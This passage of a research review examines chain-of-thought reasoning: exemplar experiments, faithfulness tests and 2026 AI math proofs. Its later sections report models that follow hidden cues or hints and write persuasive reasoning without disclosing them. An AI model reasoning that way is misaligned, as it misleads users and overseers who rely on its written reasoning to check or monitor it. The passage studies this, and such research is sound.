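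Zhao and colleagues also gave an example from a commercial model. According to The Decoder's *Yet another study doubts that LLM reasoning shows true logic*, a Gemini model correctly worked out that 1776 was a leap year, then concluded in the next sentence that it was a normal year. When The Decoder's reporter asked GPT-5-Thinking and Gemini 2.5 Pro the same question, both answered correctly. One question is weak evidence either way, but the example no longer illustrated a general weakness by the time the article appeared.

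Training a model from scratch, as the paper does, is a good way to avoid two difficulties. With a commercial model, nobody outside the company can measure how far a test problem departs from the training data, and the test may have leaked into that data. The paper concedes that letter strings lack the richness and ambiguity of natural language, and that brittleness may be subtler and depend more on the task in real use. It advises testing systems on unfamiliar problems and not trusting a chain of reasoning just because it is fluent. This advice doesn't depend on the stronger claim that such reasoning is a mirage.

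### Planning with blocks

The letter puzzles had no exemplars, so they can't show whether a model learns a procedure from its prompt. *Chain of Thoughtlessness?* tested this with Blocksworld, a planning problem in which a model rearranges blocks into given stacks, one block at a time. In the main comparison, all blocks start on the table and the model must build a single stack, which only requires finding the bottom block and adding the others in order. The exemplars showed a few blocks, while the test stacks had 3 to 20.

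The researchers wrote rationales that ranged from general to narrow. The most general explained why each action was allowed and what it changed, which would work for any planning problem of this type. Another set showed how to take every stack apart and rebuild the blocks as required, which solves any Blocksworld problem. The narrowest showed only how to build one stack from blocks on the table.

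| Prompt (accuracy on 261 single-stack problems) | GPT-4-Turbo | Claude 3 Opus | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No exemplars | 19.1% | 10.0% | 3.8% |
| Rationales for any planning problem | 15.3% | 4.6% | 6.9% |
| Rationales for any Blocksworld problem | 37.1% | 37.1% | 51.3% |
| Rationales for single stacks only | 40.6% | 24.5% | 59.3% |

The paper concludes that only the narrowest exemplars came close to the full gain, but its figures are less clear-cut. Rationales that applied to any Blocksworld problem gave GPT-4 most of the same improvement, and they worked better than the narrow ones for Claude 3 Opus. Models could evidently use a somewhat more general procedure than the test required. But they couldn't extend any of the procedures to tall stacks, where accuracy fell sharply whatever the prompt. This is good evidence that the models had not learned a general method from the exemplars,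 since adding a fifteenth block is no different in principle from adding a third.

The same study tested GPT-4-Turbo on longer versions of some familiar tasks. With Wei and colleagues' exemplars, the model tracked a coin perfectly through four possible flips, and its accuracy stayed above 90 percent until there were 31. It seems to have used a rule that works on new cases, although according to the study the task needs little more than counting. The model did much worse at joining the last letters of words as the lists grew. Its answers generally contained the right letters, but in the wrong order or number. A small change to the task, from last letters to last vowels, lowered overall accuracy across list lengths from 51 to 27 percent. Incorrect rationales again lowered accuracy only slightly, from 98.9 to 96.8 percent on coins and from 51.1 to 48.2 percent on last letters.

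Models might fail on long problems because small errors accumulate. A model that gets each step right 98 percent of the time will complete 30 steps without a mistake only about 55 percent of the time. Researchers tested this explanation with arithmetic expressions in which every result was a single digit. There are only 118 possible steps of this kind, and five models got every one right when given it alone, but GPT-4-Turbo still failed on long expressions. The researchers attribute this to an inability to learn the right algorithm from exemplars.

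But besides doing the sum, the model has to find the innermost brackets, choose the right operation and copy the rest of the expression without mistakes. Any of these could go wrong more often as the expression grows. Saparov and He likewise found that GPT-3 was better at making a deduction than at choosing which one to make. The failures are therefore evidence that the model didn't carry out a learned procedure perfectly, but they don't show that it was only matching patterns.

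### Decoding shifted letters

Prabhakar and colleagues looked for separate signs of inference and recall by having models decode words with shifted letters. Larger shifts require more counting, up to 13, after which it is quicker to count the other way, so a shift of 13 should be the hardest to decode by counting. It is also by far the most common shift in ordinary text, because people in online forums use it to hide spoilers and puzzle answers. Counting therefore can't explain why a model would do better at 13 than at 12.

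They also varied the answers, from common words such as "mariner" to nonsense such as "xcbrouw". A model that applies a rule to each letter should do equally well on both. With chain-of-thought prompting, all three factors affected GPT-4's accuracy:

- Accuracy generally fell as the shift grew from 1 to 12, then recovered as it approached 25.
- Accuracy jumped at a shift of 13.
- GPT-4 did much better when the answer was a common word.

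Claude 3 Opus and the largest Llama 3.1 model showed similar trends. Prabhakar and colleagues conclude that chain-of-thought performance reflects both memorisation and a noisy form of genuine reasoning.

For shifts of 4 and 13, they recorded whether the letters in GPT-4's chain were correct and whether its answer was correct. Their counts show which parts of the response each influence affects.

| 100 words of each kind | All letters in the chain right | Answer right | Answer right despite a wrong chain |
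|---|---|---|---|
| Common words, shift of 4 | 26 | 53 | 34 |
| Nonsense, shift of 4 | 21 | 8 | 1 |
| Common words, shift of 13 | 16 | 70 | 55 |
| Nonsense, shift of 13 | 16 | 26 | 19 |

GPT-4 decoded individual letters about as well in nonsense as in common words, and no better at a shift of 13 than at 4. It therefore seems to have produced the letters in the chain by applying a rule, with many mistakes. Familiarity mostly affected the final answer. When the answer was a common word, GPT-4 could correct a single wrong letter from the chain. With nonsense, it had no known word to guide it, yet it made 19 such corrections at a shift of 13 and only one at a shift of 4. Prabhakar and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 had also memorised in training how to go directly from the coded text to the answer for the common shift of 13.

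GPT-4's mistakes also suggest that it was carrying out a procedure rather than recalling answers. For shifts of 20 to 23, it often moved a letter the right number of places in the wrong direction.

In another version of the task, numbers replaced the letters and the exemplar showed the calculation for each one. GPT-4's accuracy was nearly perfect, compared with an average of 32 percent on letters. Prabhakar and colleagues argue that the model had the necessary reasoning ability and that a purely symbolic reasoner would have used it equally well on letters. The two versions aren't quite equivalent, however, because the letter version also requires the model to know each letter's place in the alphabet. When the researchers supplied those places and the formula, accuracy on letters improved, but the jump at 13 remained.

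This is some of the best behavioural evidence in the dispute because it allows for a model using both recall and inference. But it comes from one task and from models that were not trained to reason at length.

### Mathematical proofs in 2026

By late 2026, AI systems had solved mathematical problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. On 6 October, OpenAI published *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* along with a large collection of results from an internal model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counts 372 open problems in the collection. For 42 percent of them, the collection included a complete proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Only 78 of the results were counterexamples, which a system might find by trying many cases. Most of the others were proofs of general statements.

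Later that month, OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* announced a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, which concerns how sharply waves can focus. The proof covers every dimension and settles the Kakeya conjecture and Stein's restriction conjecture. Lean verified the proof, as the Chinese outlet 观点新媒体 reported in *OpenAI宣布三项科学新成果 数学与计算机成果通过Lean验证* (2026).

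These results refute, at least for the systems that produced them, the claim that written reasoning can't go beyond familiar solutions. No training data contained a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, because none existed, so recall of a complete solution can't explain the result. A proof is a written chain of reasoning, and the check in Lean establishes that each step follows from earlier ones.

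A defender of constrained imitation could reply, with some justification, that the systems only rearranged familiar techniques. One of the October papers proves that the Riemann zeta function, which governs how prime numbers are spaced, has no zeros in a region where mathematicians had been unable to exclude them. According to Leech and colleagues, the paper describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible. But if that counts as imitation, so does much of mathematics. Combining known rules in new ways is also the first of Shao and Cheng's criteria for true reasoning, and Zhao and colleagues' models failed to do it when they had to rotate a string twice.

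The proofs don't show that every chain of thought is inference. The same system might recall its steps on a school problem that it has seen in thousands of versions. The proofs also don't show much about how the systems found them. OpenAI released the prompts and a summary of the model's attempts for only ten of the 372 problems. The model succeeded on fewer than a tenth of the roughly 4,000 problems it tried, but that isn't evidence of recall, because nobody had solved these problems before.

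These results also provide little evidence about exemplars. The systems that produced them were trained to reason, so they write out steps without being shown a worked solution. Their success therefore doesn't show what a rationale such as the one about Leah's chocolates adds to a prompt. A model such as text-davinci-002 could still have relied heavily on recall when it solved word problems after eight exemplars, and GPT-4's behaviour on shifted letters remains good evidence that models of its generation used both recall and inference.

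Subbarao Kambhampati, a researcher on the Blocksworld study, has a different doubt about systems that reason at length. He doubts whether the text they write before an answer shows how they found it. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) reports that he calls this text "mumblings". Checking a proof can't resolve this doubt, because the proof can be valid even if the text before it is a poor record of how the system found it.

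## Whether the answer depends on the written steps

Researchers can partly test Kambhampati's doubt by altering the steps in a model's chain of thought and checking whether its answer changes. The experiments with invalid rationales altered the exemplars instead, so they don't show whether the answer depends on the steps the model writes. A model may write sound steps despite the flawed exemplars and still depend on those steps for its answer.

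Suppose a model has written 18 + 27 = 45 for the problem about Omar's stamps. An experimenter changes 45 to 46 and lets the model continue. If the model subtracts the 20 stamps sold and answers 26, the written total helped cause the answer. If it still answers 25, either it did not use the written total or it corrected the mistake.

### Cutting and corrupting the chain

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, developed the standard tests of this kind. A 175-billion-parameter assistant model answered multiple-choice questions from eight test sets, writing chains of about four sentences. They then altered the chains in four ways:

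- They cut the chain off after each sentence and asked for the answer at once.
- A second model rewrote one sentence so that it contained a mistake, and the original model continued from there.
- They replaced the whole chain with dots.
- A model that could not see the question reworded the beginning of the chain, and the original model continued from there.

In one question, 30 percent of a population owned a television, and 24 percent of those owners had at least four. In its written steps, the model multiplied the two figures and got 7.2 percent, the correct option. When a mistake inserted into these steps changed 24 to 20, the model calculated 6 percent, which was not an option, and chose 4.67 percent instead. Its answer clearly depended on the written step.

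Replacing the written steps with dots didn't improve accuracy, and rewording them barely reduced it. The benefit of the steps therefore didn't come from the extra tokens alone, or from information hidden in their exact wording.

The effect of cuts and mistakes varied widely between test sets. Each dependence score below is the share of answers that changed, from 0 to 1, averaged over all the places where Lanham and colleagues cut the chain or inserted a mistake.

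| Test set | Accuracy without a chain | Accuracy with a chain | Dependence (cuts) | Dependence (mistakes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 28% | 43% | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 42% | 43% | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| HellaSwag (completing a text) | 71% | 66% | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 82% | 84% | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 96% | 96% | 0.02 | 0.07 |

The model could answer most of the school science questions without a chain, and its chains there rarely affected the answer. On AQuA, the full chain changed the answer more than 60 percent of the time. On LogiQA, unusually, chains often changed the answer without making it more accurate, so an answer can evidently depend on steps that do not improve it.

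An answer that stays the same when the chain is cut short is harder to interpret. If the model still says 25 when an experimenter stops it after 18 + 27 = 45, it may have done the subtraction internally only because the next step was missing, when it would normally have read the result from that step. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) avoids this problem by keeping the chain at full length and replacing the tokens of one step with tokens from another problem's chain. For steps that had seemed unnecessary when the chain was cut, this lowered accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points, so the models hardly used them even when they were available. The exception was PrOntoQA, Saparov and He's test of deductions about invented categories, where accuracy fell by 8.8 points. Each step in such a deduction depends closely on earlier ones.

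A right answer after a corrupted chain doesn't prove that the model ignored the chain, either. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that models, especially larger ones, sometimes answered correctly when given only the corrupted chain, without the question. They must have recovered the answer from the chain.

### When the chain ends by stating an answer

In a simpler kind of corruption test, researchers damage only one part of a finished solution and ask the model for the answer. They treat the part whose damage lowers accuracy most as the most important. In *The Last Word Often Wins*, Gabriel Garcia shows that this can lead researchers to mistake the part of a solution that states the answer for the part that works it out.

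Garcia split GSM8K solutions into thirds and corrupted one third at a time by swapping arithmetic operators and raising numbers by one. Garcia then repeated the test without the solutions' final line, which stated the answer (e.g. "The answer is 25").

| Qwen 2.5-3B's accuracy | Intact solution | First third corrupted | Middle third corrupted | Last third corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the answer line | 97% | 98% | 97% | 21% |
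| Without the answer line | 96% | 94% | 90% | 92% |

The first row overstates how much the answer depends on the last steps, because corrupting the last third also corrupts the answer line, turning 25 into 26, and the model tends to copy that line. When the corruption is earlier, the answer line stays intact and hides its effect. Without the line, corrupting the last third lowered accuracy by 4 points instead of 76, and corrupting the middle third lowered it most. The model still needed some kind of solution, since it got only 6 percent right from the question alone.

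The result is less clear-cut for Qwen 2.5-7B. Replacing the answer line with a neutral sentence lowered its accuracy from 61 to 27 percent even when the rest of the solution was intact. On the 76 problems it solved in both formats, corrupting the last third of the solution left 3 percent of its answers correct with the answer line and 89 percent without it.

Garcia also combined correct and corrupted steps with right and wrong answer lines.

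| Accuracy | Right answer line | Wrong answer line |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5-3B, correct steps | 100% | 40% |
| Qwen 2.5-3B, corrupted steps | 95% | 2% |
| Qwen3-8B, correct steps | 100% | 35% |
| Qwen3-8B, corrupted steps | 99% | 5% |

The answer line affected the models' answers far more than the steps did, but the steps also had an effect. When the answer line was wrong, correct steps still led the models to the right answer more than a third of the time.

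To see how this varies between models, Garcia gave a wider range of them correct steps followed by a wrong stated answer.

| Model | Gave the wrong stated answer | Gave the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5-3B | 63% | 28% |
| Phi-3-mini (3.8 billion parameters) | 47% | 0% |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 100% | 0% |
| Mistral-7B | 98% | 2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 73% | 27% |
| Qwen3-14B | 48% | 52% |
| Phi-4 (14 billion) | 30% | 39% |
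| Qwen 2.5-32B | 1% | 94% |

Garcia reports that models of 3 to 7 billion parameters repeated the wrong answer 63 to 100 percent of the time. This range leaves out Phi-3-mini, which was only 33 percent accurate even when the stated answer was right. The 100 percent figure comes from a version of the test with a more forceful wrong ending, and it counts answers that match except for a stray minus sign. Under strict matching it falls to 30 percent, although the model never gave the right answer under either rule. In the milder version used for the larger models, Qwen 2.5 repeated the wrong answer 59 percent of the time with 7 billion parameters, 6 percent with 14 billion and 1 percent with 32 billion, so the different versions don't fully explain the decline with size.

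The position of the wrong answer mattered. Qwen 2.5-7B repeated it only 2 percent of the time when it came before the question. The source of the solution made little difference, since Qwen 2.5-3B followed a wrong answer line 69 percent of the time after steps it had generated itself.

At least for small models, these results weaken conclusions about which steps matter that are drawn from corrupting one part of a finished solution. Garcia also applies this criticism to Lanham and colleagues, but it is weaker there. Lanham and colleagues did not use GSM8K, and after inserting a mistake they had the model rewrite everything that followed, including any stated answer, so an old answer line could not have hidden the effect of an early mistake.

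### What the steps do as the model writes them

A model could work out an answer step by step when writing a solution, but rely on the last line when reading the finished solution. To examine the writing stage, Garcia let models write solutions to 200 GSM8K problems and interrupted them after each step to ask for the answer.

| Accuracy when stopped after | No steps | 1 step | 2 steps | 3 steps | 4 steps | Full solution |
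|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5-3B | 1.5% | 2% | 14% | 27% | 24% | 56% |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 1.5% | 2% | 8% | 14% | 16% | 49% |

The models already had the right answer after the first step in only about 4 percent of the problems they eventually solved. Garcia calls this share early commitment. If the steps only justified an answer the models already had, the models could have given that answer at any point. The low share suggests that the steps helped them reach it.

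The measure is lenient because the first step of a long problem rarely contains enough to finish it. Both models were also very poor at answering without written steps, whereas a stronger model might have the answer from the start. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) proposes a finer measure for large reasoning models. It excludes questions that the model can answer without a chain, then stops the model at each sentence of the remaining chains. It sorts the sentences by whether the model has no confident answer at that point, a confident answer that later changes, or its final answer. Sentences written after the final answer has settled might play no part in computing it.

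### Training on damaged solutions

Other researchers have corrupted the reasoning steps in training data rather than in prompts. A model that sees a bad rationale in a prompt has to interpret it with the skills it already has, but during training on thousands of examples, it can learn to ignore bad steps or to use their tokens for something unrelated to their English meaning.

In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, researchers trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 4,618 long solutions written by another model, QwQ-32B-Preview. They damaged either the content of the steps or their arrangement and measured average accuracy on four mathematics tests. The last column shows how much of the accuracy gain from training on correct solutions remained when the solutions were damaged.

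| Training solutions | Average accuracy | Share of gain kept |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.7% | |
| Correct | 66.3% | 100% |
| Ending in wrong answers | 63.1% | 67% |
| Half of the digits random | 64.2% | 78% |
| 70 percent of the digits random | 62.0% | 55% |
| All digits random | 2.7% | none |
| All steps shuffled | 56.1% | none |
| All steps deleted | 49.5% | none |
| All steps replaced with steps from other solutions | 44.5% | none |

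The paper's title ends with the claim that "structure, not content, is what matters!" The table supports the claim that structure matters better than the claim that content doesn't. Training on wrong answers or random digits reduced the gain by between a fifth and nearly half, and the model became almost useless when none of the digits were correct. It already knew arithmetic before this training and presumably kept using it as long as the examples contained some correct calculations.

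Training on shuffled steps removed the whole gain, even though the researchers left the write-up after each set of steps intact. The model also learned the disorder, beginning more than 92 percent of its responses with a word such as "Wait" or "Alternatively" before there was anything to reconsider.

Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, got a very different result with steps unrelated to the problem. They trained networks of about 380 million parameters from scratch to find paths through mazes. Many training examples included a trace of A*, a search algorithm that explores cells in order of the distance travelled so far plus the estimated distance left. The trace lists each cell as the algorithm reaches it, so a program can check whether every step is valid.

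A network trained on 500,000 mazes with only their solution paths solved 10.0 percent of new mazes of the same type. It solved 79.9 percent when the training data also included correct step-by-step traces, and 83.3 percent when the traces came from other mazes, although in that case it never wrote a valid trace. On a second type of maze, which could contain loops, it solved 89.1 percent after training with irrelevant traces and 56.2 percent after training with correct ones.

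Valmeekam and colleagues then rewarded the networks for finding correct paths. On the second type of maze, this raised the accuracy of the network trained on correct traces by 33 points, while its share of valid traces fell from 81 to 43 percent. When they replaced only some of the training traces with irrelevant ones, accuracy fell at first but recovered as the share of irrelevant traces approached 100 percent. They infer that it matters more for traces to be consistent than correct.

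A trace from another maze can't record the search for a path through this one. The network may still use the extra tokens for computation, like the networks that learned to solve tasks while writing only dots. *State over Tokens* (2025) argues that written steps store the state of a computation between runs of the network and that their English meaning is a poor guide to what they store. Alternatively, the network may have learned about mazes in general from the traces during training. Removing the traces at test time would help distinguish these explanations.

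Irrelevant rationales hurt accuracy far more in Wang and colleagues' prompts, leading text-davinci-002 to write irrelevant reasoning and wrong answers. The maze networks wrote irrelevant steps too, but training had also rewarded them for producing the right path after those steps.

The maze result does not extend to all tasks. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer, Kambhampati and colleagues, 2026) used artificial school mathematics problems whose solutions a program can check. The researchers trained small networks on problems with up to 15 operations and tested them on longer ones. A model that always answered zero would be right about 15 percent of the time.

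| Training solutions | Up to 15 operations | 15 operations | 20 operations | 23 operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100.0% | 98.8% | 83.3% | 58.0% |
| Taken from other problems | 81.7% | 19.9% | 16.5% | 17.4% |
| Answers only | 87.6% | 24.7% | 18.0% | 17.7% |
| First 10 percent of sentences scrambled | 99.9% | 98.5% | 83.9% | 60.1% |
| First 30 percent scrambled | 98.6% | 74.9% | 43.5% | 27.8% |

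Puduppully and colleagues stress that networks trained on irrelevant solutions still solved 82 percent of the familiar problems. But the network that wrote no steps did better, so the irrelevant steps didn't help here.

In the scrambled solutions, the first sentences became a single block of the same words and numbers in random order, followed by the rest of the solution. The networks trained on them wrote no solutions that passed the checker. Yet scrambling the first 10 percent of sentences did not reduce answer accuracy, and the network trained with 30 percent scrambled still did much better on problems with 20 operations than the one trained without steps. Steps that a reader can't follow may therefore still help to produce the answer, provided they contain information about the problem.

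### When written steps lower accuracy

Written steps can also hurt performance. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *The Curse of CoT*, gave 16 models about 8,600 problems from nine datasets. Each problem showed several inputs with their outputs, and the model had to work out the rule and apply it to a new input. The inputs included sentences, lists of numbers and grids of symbols. The exemplars had no rationales, and the models either answered directly or reasoned first.

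Direct answers were more accurate by an average of 5.1 percentage points, a relative difference of about 20 percent. The gap was widest on symbolic problems. On two datasets where the researchers could vary the number of exemplars, the gap grew as they added more.

In one problem, the rule was to keep everything after the first zero, so that 81, 18, 0, 41, 0, 89 became 41, 0, 89. The new list was 18, 91, 89, 21, 0, 53, 40, 93. Llama-3.1-405B wrote that the rule picked out numbers smaller than the one before, and wrote a program to do so. The program would have returned 89, 21, 53, 40, but the model still gave the right answer, 53, 40, 93.

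Zheng and colleagues explain such cases by distinguishing two kinds of reasoning. In explicit reasoning, the model states a rule in words and applies it. Implicit reasoning takes place inside the network, as when a model answers directly. When they tested the two parts of explicit reasoning separately, models were better at applying a given rule than at finding one. On MiniSCAN, which uses an invented language, models both found the rule and applied it correctly on only 5.3 percent of problems, but their chain-of-thought answers were right on 16.7 percent.

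They then looked at the problems that models solved with a chain of thought. Cases where the model failed to find the rule but could answer directly were 7.5 times as common as the reverse on number lists, and 3.6 times as common on MiniSCAN. Because these counts combine separate runs, they show that the model could have answered without written steps, but not that it did so when it wrote a chain. The list example is stronger evidence, because the wrong program and the right answer are in the same response.

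Writing steps also puts text between the exemplars and the answer, which seems to make implicit reasoning worse. When models had to recite Shakespeare's sonnets or count down from a large number before answering, accuracy generally fell as the recitation grew longer. Moving a model's own reasoning ahead of the exemplars improved its accuracy, though direct answers were still more accurate. On two datasets, irrelevant recitation lowered accuracy less than actual reasoning did, so wrong rules must also have misled the models.

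Reasoning models also had this problem. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 26.8 percent on three of the datasets, compared with 28.4 percent for direct answers from Gemini 1.5 Pro, and used about 12 times as many tokens. Current models are much better at finding rules, so the gap may be smaller now.

### When the steps carry the computation

Whether a model needs its written steps depends on both the problem and the model. Lanham and colleagues measured how often written steps changed the answers of models of different sizes. On seven of the eight test sets, the steps changed a 13-billion-parameter model's answers more often than a 175-billion-parameter model's. Models with fewer than 13 billion parameters gained little from written steps, probably because they could not write useful ones.

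The same pattern appeared in sums of 2 to 16 numbers, where the difficulty could be controlled. Larger models depended less on their chains of thought at each difficulty level, and every model depended on them more as the sums got harder. One model could therefore need written steps for a sum that another could solve without them.

We would expect this, since a network's fixed number of layers limits how much it can compute before each token. A better model can compute more in one pass, but some problems will still exceed its limit. A strong current model can probably do the two operations in the stamp problem easily within one pass, so it may not need its written steps to reach the answer.

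Puduppully and colleagues found the change within a single kind of network. Networks trained on irrelevant solutions, which had to find the answer without readable steps to help them, solved nearly every problem of up to four operations and 82 to 96 percent of those with five to seven. Their accuracy was only 30 percent at 11 operations and 20 percent at 15, where networks with correct steps were still almost perfect.

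Written steps help most when the method is known and the difficulty is in carrying it out. Difficulty alone does not make them useful. Zheng and colleagues' problems were hard for every model, but writing out steps did not help when the model could not state the rule.

Steps can also be necessary without being correct. Puduppully and colleagues checked the solutions of the network trained only on correct solutions. Among its right answers, the share with invalid steps rose from 0.5 percent at 15 operations to 7.5 percent at 20 and 31.6 percent at 23. The steps were therefore least reliable on the longest problems, where the network most needed them. At 23 operations, just over half of the invalid solutions had no errors of arithmetic or form. The checker rejected them only because they did not match the relations stated in the problem, usually because a step used the wrong quantity.

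## How far the written reasoning can be trusted

A model's written steps can be necessary for reaching its answer and still mislead readers, as happened with Puduppully and colleagues' networks on the longest problems. How much this matters depends on what the reader wants from a chain of thought. A student copying out a solution wants each step to follow from the given facts and earlier steps. Someone who suspects bias wants to know everything that influenced the answer, including parts of the prompt that should have made no difference. A company deciding whether to use the model wants to predict what it will do in similar cases.

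A chain can meet any one of these needs without meeting the others. Suppose a user adds "I think it's 25" to the problem about Omar's stamps, and the model settles on 25 because of this remark. It writes 18 + 27 = 45 and 45 − 20 = 25. Both steps are valid, but they don't show the effect of the remark. A reader relying on them would also expect the model to answer 25 if the user suggested 24, when it would actually argue for 24.

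Written reasoning can also disclose what influenced an answer without being correct or making the model predictable. The model might write that the user thinks the answer is 24, that it will go along with this, and that 18 + 27 = 44 and 44 − 20 = 24. The reader learns what influenced the answer, but the addition is false. If the model follows such suggestions only occasionally, the reader can't predict its next answer either.

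Suppose every exemplar needed only one addition. The model might then write 18 + 27 = 45 and answer 45, leaving out the sale. The conclusion doesn't follow, and the chain doesn't mention the exemplars, but a reader can still correctly predict from it that the model will leave out the sale in the next problem.

Researchers use the word "faithfulness" for more than one of these properties. In *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024) call an explanation faithful if it helps people predict the model's behaviour on other relevant inputs. In *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2025) count a biased chain of thought as faithful only if it names the bias as a factor in the decision.

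Readers can fail to predict a model's answers from its written reasoning even when nobody has planted a bias in the prompt. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) describes models that answered yes to both "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?", with a coherent-looking argument each time. Someone who read only the first argument would have expected the model to answer no to the second question.

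### Exemplars whose answers are all (A)

In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin, Michael and colleagues used exemplars to test whether models disclose what influences their answers. They gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 multiple-choice tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, and reordered the options in the exemplars so that the correct one was always (A). The exemplars were still accurate, but the position of the right answer now followed a pattern that has no bearing on a new question.

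*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) reports that when the answer options in the exemplars were reordered so that (A) was always correct, models drifted towards (A) on new questions. The models never mentioned the reordering in their chains of thought, and they wrote detailed arguments for the wrong answers. Accuracy fell by as much as 36 percent. That is the largest drop in a study that also tested other influences, such as a user suggesting an answer, so the drop from the (A) exemplars alone may have been smaller.

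A model can copy an answer letter from its exemplars and write a plausible argument for it. If 39 were option (A) in a multiple-choice version of the Leah exemplar, for example, the model might choose (A) for a new question and argue for it using that question's facts. When text-davinci-002 imitated exemplars with irrelevant rationales, readers could see the problem because its chains were about the wrong subject. Here the copying is harder to see, because the chain may share only its layout and final letter with the exemplars. Experiments that damage only the rationales would also miss it, because the copied feature is in the answers.

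Chua and colleagues ran a similar test on GPT-3.5-Turbo. They put a black square next to the correct answers in the exemplars and next to a wrong answer in the new question. The model chose that wrong answer 52 percentage points more often than without the squares. The researchers also read 1,040 responses in which models had followed one of several biases. The models occasionally mentioned a user's suggestion or an argument in the prompt, but they never mentioned the squares.

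One of their examples shows how persuasive such reasoning can be. With an unbiased prompt, GPT-3.5 argued that oil spills typically reduce the nutrients available to plants, which supported option A. With a prompt biased towards B, it argued that oil can break down and increase those nutrients. On MMLU, a test covering many academic subjects, 27.2 percent of its responses contained biased reasoning that was logically coherent and supported the answer, so looking for gaps in the logic would not have exposed them.

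Chua and colleagues then trained the model to give the same reasoning whether or not a user had suggested an answer. This reduced the effect of the squares from 52 to 21 points, even though the training included no squares. Further training without any biased prompts also reduced the effect, to 34 points, so only part of the improvement came from the method. The training makes the written reasoning more trustworthy by weakening hidden influences, but it does not teach the model to disclose those that remain.

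Later models have some of the same weaknesses. Balasubramanian and colleagues repeated the test in which the right answer always comes first, this time including models trained to reason. The reasoning models disclosed more obvious cues, such as marks beside the correct answers, somewhat more often than other models, but they rarely mentioned the position. Perhaps models mention a cue when relying on it seems reasonable, although Balasubramanian and colleagues say they have no theory to explain the difference. *From Raw Corpora to Domain Benchmarks* (2025) used computer science questions from MMLU and put every exemplar's answer at the same letter. Scores changed most in smaller models, but they also changed in larger ones.

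Ordinary exemplars can have a similar effect. In *When Chain-of-Thought Backfires* (2026), exemplars lowered a medical model's accuracy by 11.9 points from 47.6 percent. They also increased the average gap between how often the model chose each answer letter and how often that letter was right, from 0.137 to 0.472. But in Balasubramanian and colleagues' tests with images, many models had large biases toward one position even without exemplars, and biased exemplars significantly increased them only in models trained with reinforcement learning.

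A careful reader can sometimes spot the problem because the reasoning contradicts the answer. One chain in these tests described a refrigerator as more distant than a door, but ended with the answer that the refrigerator was closer. The medical model's output described tuberculosis as "rare in children" but still gave it as the answer, option A. Balasubramanian and colleagues found such reversals more often when a bias pointed to the wrong answer, and suggest using them as a warning sign. This sign is absent from arguments like the one about oil spills, where the reasoning and the answer agree.

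### Hints that models use without mentioning

Reasoning models often fail to mention what influenced their answers, even though their much longer chains give them more room to do so. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues added hints to multiple-choice questions and checked whether models mentioned the hints they had used. According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), they found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 percent. Chains that left out the hint also tended to be longer than those that mentioned it.

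Young repeated the experiment with 12 openly available reasoning models and 498 questions. Each model answered every question without a hint and then with hints pointing to a wrong option. Young counted a hint as influential if the model switched to the hinted option. The written reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7 percent of the 10,276 such cases. The rate ranged from 39.7 percent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size explained little of the variation.

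These figures depend heavily on what counts as acknowledgement. For Young's main measure, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the chain relied on the hint to reach its answer. A second method searched for telltale phrases, such as a mention of the professor, and passed only the chains without them to a panel of three models.

| Hint in the prompt | Acknowledged (Claude Sonnet 4) | Acknowledged (phrases, then panel) |
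|---|---|---|
| The model chose this option in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Hidden data about the question lists this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained this answer without authorisation | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The large difference for the professor suggests that many chains mentioned the professor's opinion without giving it as a reason for the answer. A reader of such a chain could easily conclude that the model had considered the opinion and then reached the same answer independently.

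DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 percent in Young's study, nearly twice its score in Chen and colleagues'. The difference is weak evidence that reasoning models have become more open, because Young's hints were more explicit, the judge used a broader definition of acknowledgement, and the model may have changed between the studies. Young also left out a sixth cue, moving the wrong option to position (A), because it rarely changed answers and added no text for the classifier to find. The published rates therefore don't cover the cue most like Turpin and colleagues' exemplars.

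Tests that use hints pointing to wrong answers may also overstate how often models disclose a hint's influence. Young describes a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6 percent of harmful hints in logic puzzles but fewer than 2 percent of helpful ones. Balasubramanian and colleagues likewise found that reasoning models mentioned a bias more often when it conflicted with the right answer. Models may therefore disclose least when their answers are right and users have the least reason to check.

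Reasoning models usually write a long stretch of thinking before a shorter answer for the user, and someone who reads only the answer will miss most of what the model discloses. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a hint had changed the answer. The model acknowledged the hint only in its thinking in 55.4 percent of them, only in its answer in 0.5 percent, and in neither place in 11.8 percent, which leaves about 32 percent where it acknowledged the hint in both.

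### A penalty on written reasoning

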